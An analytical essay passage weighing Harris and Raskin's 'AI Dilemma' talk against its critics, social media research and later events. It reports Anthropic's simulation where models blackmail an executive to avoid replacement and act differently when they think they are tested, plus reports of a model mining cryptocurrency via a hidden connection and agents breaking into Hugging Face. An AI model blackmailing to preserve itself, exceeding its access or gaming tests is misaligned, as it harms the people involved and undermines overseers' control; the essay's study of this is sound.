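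Raskin immediately restated the claim in a milder form, saying that the model had "research-grade chemistry knowledge" that people found only after its release. That is much more plausible, because training a model on a large part of the internet exposes it to a lot of chemistry. The milder claim would also have been enough to support the talk's argument that companies were releasing products before they knew what was in them. Wei and colleagues also support that argument, writing that researchers probably don't know the full range of tasks that language models can perform.

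### "Gollems" and the charge of anthropomorphism

"Taught themselves" is a defensible description of how language models acquire most skills, but "silently" suggests concealment, when in fact nobody had run the test. As evidence that nobody understood these abilities, Harris cited a line he credited to Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, that there are "few compelling explanations for why such abilities emerge". The line comes from the paper by Wei and colleagues, which has 16 authors including Dean, and the passage goes straight on to suggest some partial explanations, including the scoring. "Few compelling explanations" is also a weaker claim than Harris's gloss, "nobody knows".

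Weiss-Blatt criticizes the name "Gollem", arguing that treating AI as a creature exaggerates what it can do and leads to misguided fears. Harris cautioned that the models had no minds or goals of their own, and Raskin did the same when he discussed a chatbot that had told the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife.

They didn't stick to it, however. Harris then compared the standard method of training models to behave, in which people rate the models' answers, to clicker-training a nine-year-old, who will disobey "as soon as you leave the room". The comparison only works if the child has wishes of its own, which Harris had said the models lacked. An audience could reasonably have concluded that the models had wishes after all.

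Such wording may not do much harm by itself. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), Americans gave their opinions before and after reading articles about AI. Some read human-like wording, such as that nobody understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read plainer wording, such as that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Among the 718 people in these two groups, the wording made little or no difference to views on subjects such as losing control of AI. A separate group read articles about catastrophic dangers, and their views did shift.

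This suggests that critics should worry more about the talk's alarming content than about the word "Gollem". But Hou and colleagues measured opinions after one sitting, so they can't rule out a gradual effect. They also used neutral explainers and did not test anything as vivid as a clay monster.

### The blackmail simulation

By 2026 Harris had dropped the caveat about agents. In an April interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he called AI "the first technology that thinks and makes its own decisions". His main example was an experiment in which a model reads a fictional company's emails and learns that the company will replace it and that an executive is having an affair. In his account, the model "spontaneously" decides to blackmail the executive to keep itself alive. He said researchers then tested the other leading models and "they all do the blackmail behavior between 79 and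 96% of the time".

The experiment is real, and Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes it in detail. But the company tested 16 models, and seven of them blackmailed less than 79% of the time. Harris probably took his range from the chart at the top of the report, which shows only five models, all between 79% and 96%, rather than from the full results further down.

| Model (developer) | Conflicting goal and threat of replacement | Threat of replacement only |
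|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 95% | 78% |
| Grok 3 Beta (xAI) | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 9% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 0% |

Harris had made the same claim in a November 2025 interview, transcribed in The Singju Post (2025), where he guessed that xAI's model "might have done it 96% of the time". The correct figure was 80%. The news report *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail* adds that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini blackmailed 9% and 1% of the time in an adapted version of the scenario.

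Harris also left out half of the setup when he described a machine trying to stay alive. In the version that produced blackmail rates of 79% to 96%, Anthropic had told each model to serve American interests, and the replacement model was going to work against that goal. When Anthropic removed this conflict and kept only the threat of replacement, the rates for the five models in its opening chart ranged from 0% to 86%. Self-preservation might explain much of Claude Opus 4's blackmail, but it can't explain GPT-4.1's, which stopped altogether once the conflict was gone.

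Harris said that people at the White House had dismissed the result because the researchers were "coaxing the model". They have a point, since Anthropic says it kept rewriting the prompts to make bad behavior more likely in two of its own models. It also closed off the alternatives by implying that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the chief executive was out of reach. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment team as saying that the point of the exercise was to have "visceral" results to describe to policymakers.

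Anthropic defends the tests as normal safety testing, in which engineers look for the conditions under which a system fails. Nobody told the models to blackmail anyone, and the prompts also worked on other companies' models, although Anthropic had tuned the prompts only on its own. None of the models resorted to blackmail when there was neither a threat nor a conflict. This counts against the word "spontaneously", but it also shows that the models were responding to the threat or the conflict, not merely to finding a secret in an inbox. When explicitly told not to use personal affairs as leverage, Claude Opus 4 still resorted to blackmail 37% of the time, down from 96%.

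Another possibility is that the models recognized a test and played along. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real before acting. It blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in under 7% of those where it concluded it was being tested. If those conclusions were genuine, which Anthropic says is uncertain, the simulation may have understated the problem. When it published the results, Anthropic said it knew of no case of such blackmail outside a simulation.

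Harris told listeners in April 2026 that Anthropic had since trained a newer model not to blackmail in the simulation. He added that models had become better at noticing tests and changing their behavior, which made a good score less reassuring. To answer the objection that the models had been coaxed, he cited a different case. By his account, a model that Alibaba was training opened a hidden connection to the outside world and began mining cryptocurrency. If he is right, that is better evidence of unprompted misbehavior than the blackmail experiment, but it doesn't support the 79% to 96% figure.

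In May 2026, Anthropic's researchers traced the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival, according to The Next Web (2026). On this account, the model was continuing a familiar kind of story, so Harris's talk of a machine that wants to live seems overstated. But a model with access to a real email account could still send an executive the same threat for the same reason.

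## Social media, later events and the charge of moral panic

Tests of models can show that companies released products they did not understand, but Harris and Raskin relied on the history of social media to argue that this would damage society. In a 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Harris said that the talk challenged the "myth" that nobody can know which way the future will go. He thinks incentives make it predictable: social media companies raced for attention and society suffered, so a race between AI companies should end in a similar way.

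Harris himself mentioned a weak point in the comparison in 2023, when he told the audience that the new AI was "not even optimizing for anything particularly". A feed that carries advertising earns more when people scroll for longer, but OpenAI was selling subscriptions to ChatGPT and gained little from a longer chat. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, so the comparison is now stronger.

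### The case against *The Social Dilemma*

The film's evidence on teenagers consists mostly of trends. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt says that hospital admissions for self-harm among American girls aged 10 to 14 had risen 189% since 2009, as social media spread. Other things changed in those years too, so the trend alone doesn't show how much of the rise, if any, was due to social media.

The filmmakers also left out contrary research. Orben and Przybylski's *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019) found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' well-being. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro found in 2017 that polarization grew fastest among older Americans, who used the internet least.

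Reviewers were hardest on the dramatized scenes. In a control room, three algorithms, all played by one actor, lure a teenager back to his phone with news of his ex-girlfriend's new relationship. The teenager drifts into an extremist movement, and the police detain him at a rally. Real recommendation software estimates what a user is likely to click on and has no plan for that person. John Naughton defended the scenes in *The Guardian*, arguing that it is very hard to explain the manipulation to people who are enjoying it.

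Facebook replied in October 2020 with *What "The Social Dilemma" Gets Wrong*, which called social media a "scapegoat" for complex problems. The company said it had changed its feed in 2018 to favor posts from friends and family, even though this cut the time people spent on Facebook by 50 million hours a day. It also said, correctly, that polarization was older than Facebook. But in 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked documents in which Facebook's own staff warned that the 2018 change rewarded angry posts.

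Critics of the AI talk repeated these complaints. According to The Daily Beast, Levy compared the film's tone to *Reefer Madness*, the 1930s film about the horrors of marijuana. Anslow singled out Harris's remark in the film that nobody had said such things about the bicycle. The remark is false, because doctors and clergymen said them in the 1890s. In Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt quotes Harris's claim that two billion people would have "thoughts that they didn't intend to have" because of designers' decisions. She argues that he had no evidence for that claim and has none for comparing AI to nuclear weapons.

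The faults in *The Social Dilemma* matter because Harris's forecast for AI depends on how much damage social media did, though his mistake about bicycles doesn't make his warning about chatbots wrong.

### How much harm social media has done

Some of the best evidence on adults comes from experiments that paid people to quit social media. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott and colleagues studied about 35,000 users, some of whom left for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. Leaving Facebook improved a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04. The larger effect would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

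That is a small benefit, though the experiment can't measure everything Harris was worried about. He said a teenager without an account is left out because everyone else has one. Someone who quits alone still lives among people who haven't, so the gain could be larger if a whole school quit.

Studies that follow young people over time have produced conflicting results. Nagata and colleagues reported in May 2025 that, among nearly 12,000 American children, those who increased their social media use tended to have more symptoms of depression a year later. Children whose symptoms increased did not tend to use social media more a year later, which is some evidence against the idea that unhappy children simply go online more. In January 2026, however, Cheng and colleagues at the University of Manchester reported no sign that heavier use led to later anxiety or depression among about 25,000 English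 pupils aged 11 to 14.

The evidence on polarization is mixed too. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months, and the users' political attitudes hardly changed. In a study published in *Science* in November 2025, Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile political posts down people's X feeds for ten days, and the users' feelings toward the other party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale. Both results can be right, because a chronological feed can still be full of hostile posts.

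Courts have recently been harder on social media companies than most researchers have. A court filing unsealed in November 2025 alleged that Meta, which owns Facebook, had shelved a 2020 study after people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said the study's method was flawed. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking a consumer protection law. The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said their products had damaged her mental health.

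The Los Angeles jurors decided that the products had harmed one person, which does not show how much they harm the average user. The average effect can be small even if a minority of users are seriously harmed. This evidence gives Harris a decent precedent of companies that competed for attention, hurt some of their users and were slow to admit it, but it falls far short of establishing a "breakdown of democracy".

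### What the critics disagree about

Levy's objection was the mildest, since he accepted many of the talk's points and mainly disliked its tone. Harris could have answered most of it by giving the same talk more calmly.

In Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt writes that panic is the "product", career and income of people like Harris, and she calls this "Panic-as-a-Business". She lists seven criteria for an AI doomer, all of which a person must meet to qualify, and says that Harris meets them all but the AI critic Gary Marcus does not.

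The transcript of the talk doesn't support this. One of the marks is saying AI should be stopped, but Harris said "This is not about stopping the research", and the open letter he later signed asked only for a six-month pause. Another is believing that only he and a few chosen people can stop it, but he and Raskin wanted a televised public discussion and said they did not know the answers. A third is ignoring trade-offs, but they spent several minutes on competition with China.

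The point about money is stronger, because the Center for Humane Technology ends the web page for its May 2023 episode with a request for donations. But most nonprofits do the same, and a warning that raises money may still be correct.

Her other charge is that talk of catastrophe distracts people from real harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present problems such as bias and misinformation. Distraction could still occur in a legislature, because politicians' time may be scarcer than the public's concern.

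Techno-optimists see the danger in slowing down. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) argues that AI will speed up medicine, science and economic growth, and that the greatest risk is China winning the AI race. Anslow adds that precaution has done harm in the past, saying that opposition to nuclear power increased carbon emissions and that fear of overpopulation led to forced sterilizations in China.

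These downsides are real, and the talk spent little time on them. But they are mainly reasons not to stop AI, whereas Harris asked for slower public release. Anslow's examples also include only warnings he thinks were mistaken. Alan Jacobs, a writer who annotated Andreessen's essay, asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted bad outcomes from a technology, and if so, why those people are missing from Pessimists Archive, the collection of past scares that Anslow runs and Andreessen recommends.

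Andreessen does not name Harris. He divides supporters of regulation into sincere "Baptists" and self-interested "Bootleggers", and says that people paid to attack AI by "universities, think tanks, activist groups, and media outlets" are probably Bootleggers. The links beside this sentence lead, in the same order as his list, to Stanford, Brookings, the Center's podcast page for "The AI Dilemma" and *The Washington Post*, so the talk seems to be his example for "activist groups".

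Jacobs checked the Stanford link and found that researchers who already worked there had reported benefits as well as concerns, so it is a poor example of people being paid to attack AI. Andreessen has a much larger financial interest. Fortune (2023) notes that AI is central to many of the start-ups he invests in, and he closes the essay by saying that his firm backs as many AI engineers as it can.

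Anslow's article has factual errors besides misdating the talk. It calls Levy the editor in chief of *Wired*, when he was its editor at large. It also says that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI, called for nuclear strikes on server farms, when he had written about airstrikes on rogue data centers.

### Whether "moral panic" fits

The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term "moral panic" famous in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of the British reaction to fights between teenage groups called mods and rockers. Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda later set out five criteria for a moral panic in *Moral Panics* (1994).

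| Criterion | Meaning | Alarm about AI since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | Many people become more worried | Fits |
| Hostility | They treat some group as the enemy | Fits the talk poorly, since it blamed a race that companies were "caught" in |
| Consensus | People widely agree that the threat is serious | Fits in part, since experts and investors disagree openly |
| Disproportion | The worry is greater than the danger | Disputed |
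| Volatility | The alarm flares up and then fades | It flared up in 2023 but had not faded by late 2026 |

Most of the dispute is about whether the fear is out of proportion to the danger. To show that it is, a critic needs some independent estimate of the danger. Nobody has a good one for human extinction, as the guesswork in the AI Impacts survey shows. A critic who calls fear of extinction a panic is assuming that the risk is low, on little more evidence than Harris had for suggesting that it was high. Andreessen concedes that a moral panic can grow out of a legitimate concern, so even if the label fits, the concern may still be justified.

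The talk's shorter-term forecasts are a better test, because enough time has passed to check them.

### How the forecasts turned out

When Raskin called 2024 "the last human election", he was predicting that the side with more computing power would win later ones. No major election since then is known to have gone that way. Fakes did not overwhelm the 2024 campaigns either. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), found that about half were not meant to deceive, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

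Raskin had a better case on persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that conversations with chatbots shifted political opinions. But extra training in persuasion and the choice of instructions made more difference than the size of the model, which counts against the idea that whoever has the biggest computer wins.

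Raskin said that in 2023 "all content-based verification breaks" and that it "just does not work". Some of it did break. In early 2024, Hong Kong police said a finance worker had paid out about $25 million after a video call in which every apparent colleague was a deepfake. In July 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that AI had "fully defeated" voiceprints as a way of proving identity and that some banks still accepted them.

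The banks' behavior shows that Raskin was wrong about how fast the collapse would happen, and most people still trust a relative's voice on the phone. But he was right about the direction, and even Andreessen proposes that people use cryptographic signatures to prove that they and their videos are real.

Raskin said AI had beaten forecasters' predictions on a test of competition mathematics problems and would probably reach "100% of these tests this year". By August 2023, researchers had got GPT-4 to 84% by letting it write and run code. OpenAI's o1 reached about 95% on a sample of the problems in September 2024, so Raskin was less than a year too early. His guess was far better than that of the forecasters he was criticizing, who had expected 52% by the middle of 2025.

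Harris and Raskin predicted that companies would compete to build the chatbot with the most intimate relationship with each user. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit, 72% of teenagers said they had tried an AI companion. xAI released a flirtatious animated companion in July 2025. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, after a mother sued it over her 14-year-old son's suicide.

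This was the talk's best forecast, although intimate uses have not come to dominate the market. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by OpenAI researchers and co-authors, classed only 1.9% of messages as about relationships and personal reflection. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so even that small share is a lot of messages.

On this record, Harris and Raskin exaggerated how fast and completely things would change, but the dangers they described were mostly real. Their warnings only loosely fit the criterion of disproportion for a moral panic. Their main request, that companies slow the public release of new models, was a fairly mild response to those dangers.

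### Harris's replies

Harris and Raskin answered objections in the Center for Humane Technology's May 2023 episode on "AI myths". The five myths on the Center's published list are that AI's benefits outweigh its harms, that rapid release is the only way to make it safe, that slowing down would lose the race with China, that AI is "just a tool", and that the main danger comes from bad actors. Andreessen made versions of several of these arguments a month later, so the episode was a reasonable reply to techno-optimists.

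Nothing on the list concerns the survey or the claims about emergent abilities, so it was not a reply to the fact-checkers. The Center did issue a correction about the role of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Since it was evidently willing to fix that small error, its silence on the survey is harder to excuse.

Harris answered the charge of panic most directly two years later, in his TED talk *The Narrow Path* (Harris, 2025). He recalled warning about social media on the same stage eight years earlier. People had thought "maybe this is just a moral panic", he said, and then "the evidence of harm rolled in".

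This is a good answer to anyone who thinks calling a warning a panic refutes it. It doesn't show that the warning about AI is right, since people have also dismissed many false alarms as panics. It also assumes the dispute over social media is settled. Harris's evidence was that young people are "the most anxious and depressed generation of our lifetime", which is the same argument from a trend that the film made. The court cases have since helped his case, but the research is still divided.

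Harris chose his other examples as selectively as Anslow did. He cited the nuclear test ban, limits on editing human embryos and the treaty that protected the ozone layer, all cases in which he thinks restraint worked. Several of his proposals were again modest, such as restricting manipulative AI companions for children, making developers liable for their products and protecting whistleblowers.

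### *The AI Doc*

In April 2023, Weiss-Blatt predicted that Harris would follow *The Social Dilemma* with a documentary about AI. *The AI Doc*, directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, reached cinemas three years later and revived the argument. Harris told the Associated Press that he hoped it would be "kind of like" *An Inconvenient Truth* or *The Social Dilemma* for AI. Weiss-Blatt called this a "glaring warning sign" and wrote that the film "absorbs the panic rather than investigates it". She also complained that the film presents the worst predictions first.

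Others disagreed about where Harris stands in the film. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* groups him with AI's prominent critics, opposite the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Futures Garden's *Center for Humane Technology*, a hostile profile, says the film presents him as a moderate between people who expect extinction and people who want to speed up AI development. TheWrap's *‘The AI Doc’ Review* (2026) attacks the film as an "unproductive both-sides documentary", nearly the opposite of Weiss-Blatt's complaint. Rotten Tomatoes counted 49 favorable reviews out of 56.

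On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), Harris again rejected the idea that he was spreading doom. He said that seeing the risks clearly was "the opposite", because it lets people decide what to steer toward.

By October, Democracy Now! was reporting that AI-driven hacks and other incidents since the film's release had further alarmed people who study the subject. The most relevant came in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an August 2026 investigation by the evaluator METR. The break-in makes it harder to dismiss loss of control as science fiction, but it was far less severe than the extinction Harris had asked his audience to imagine.
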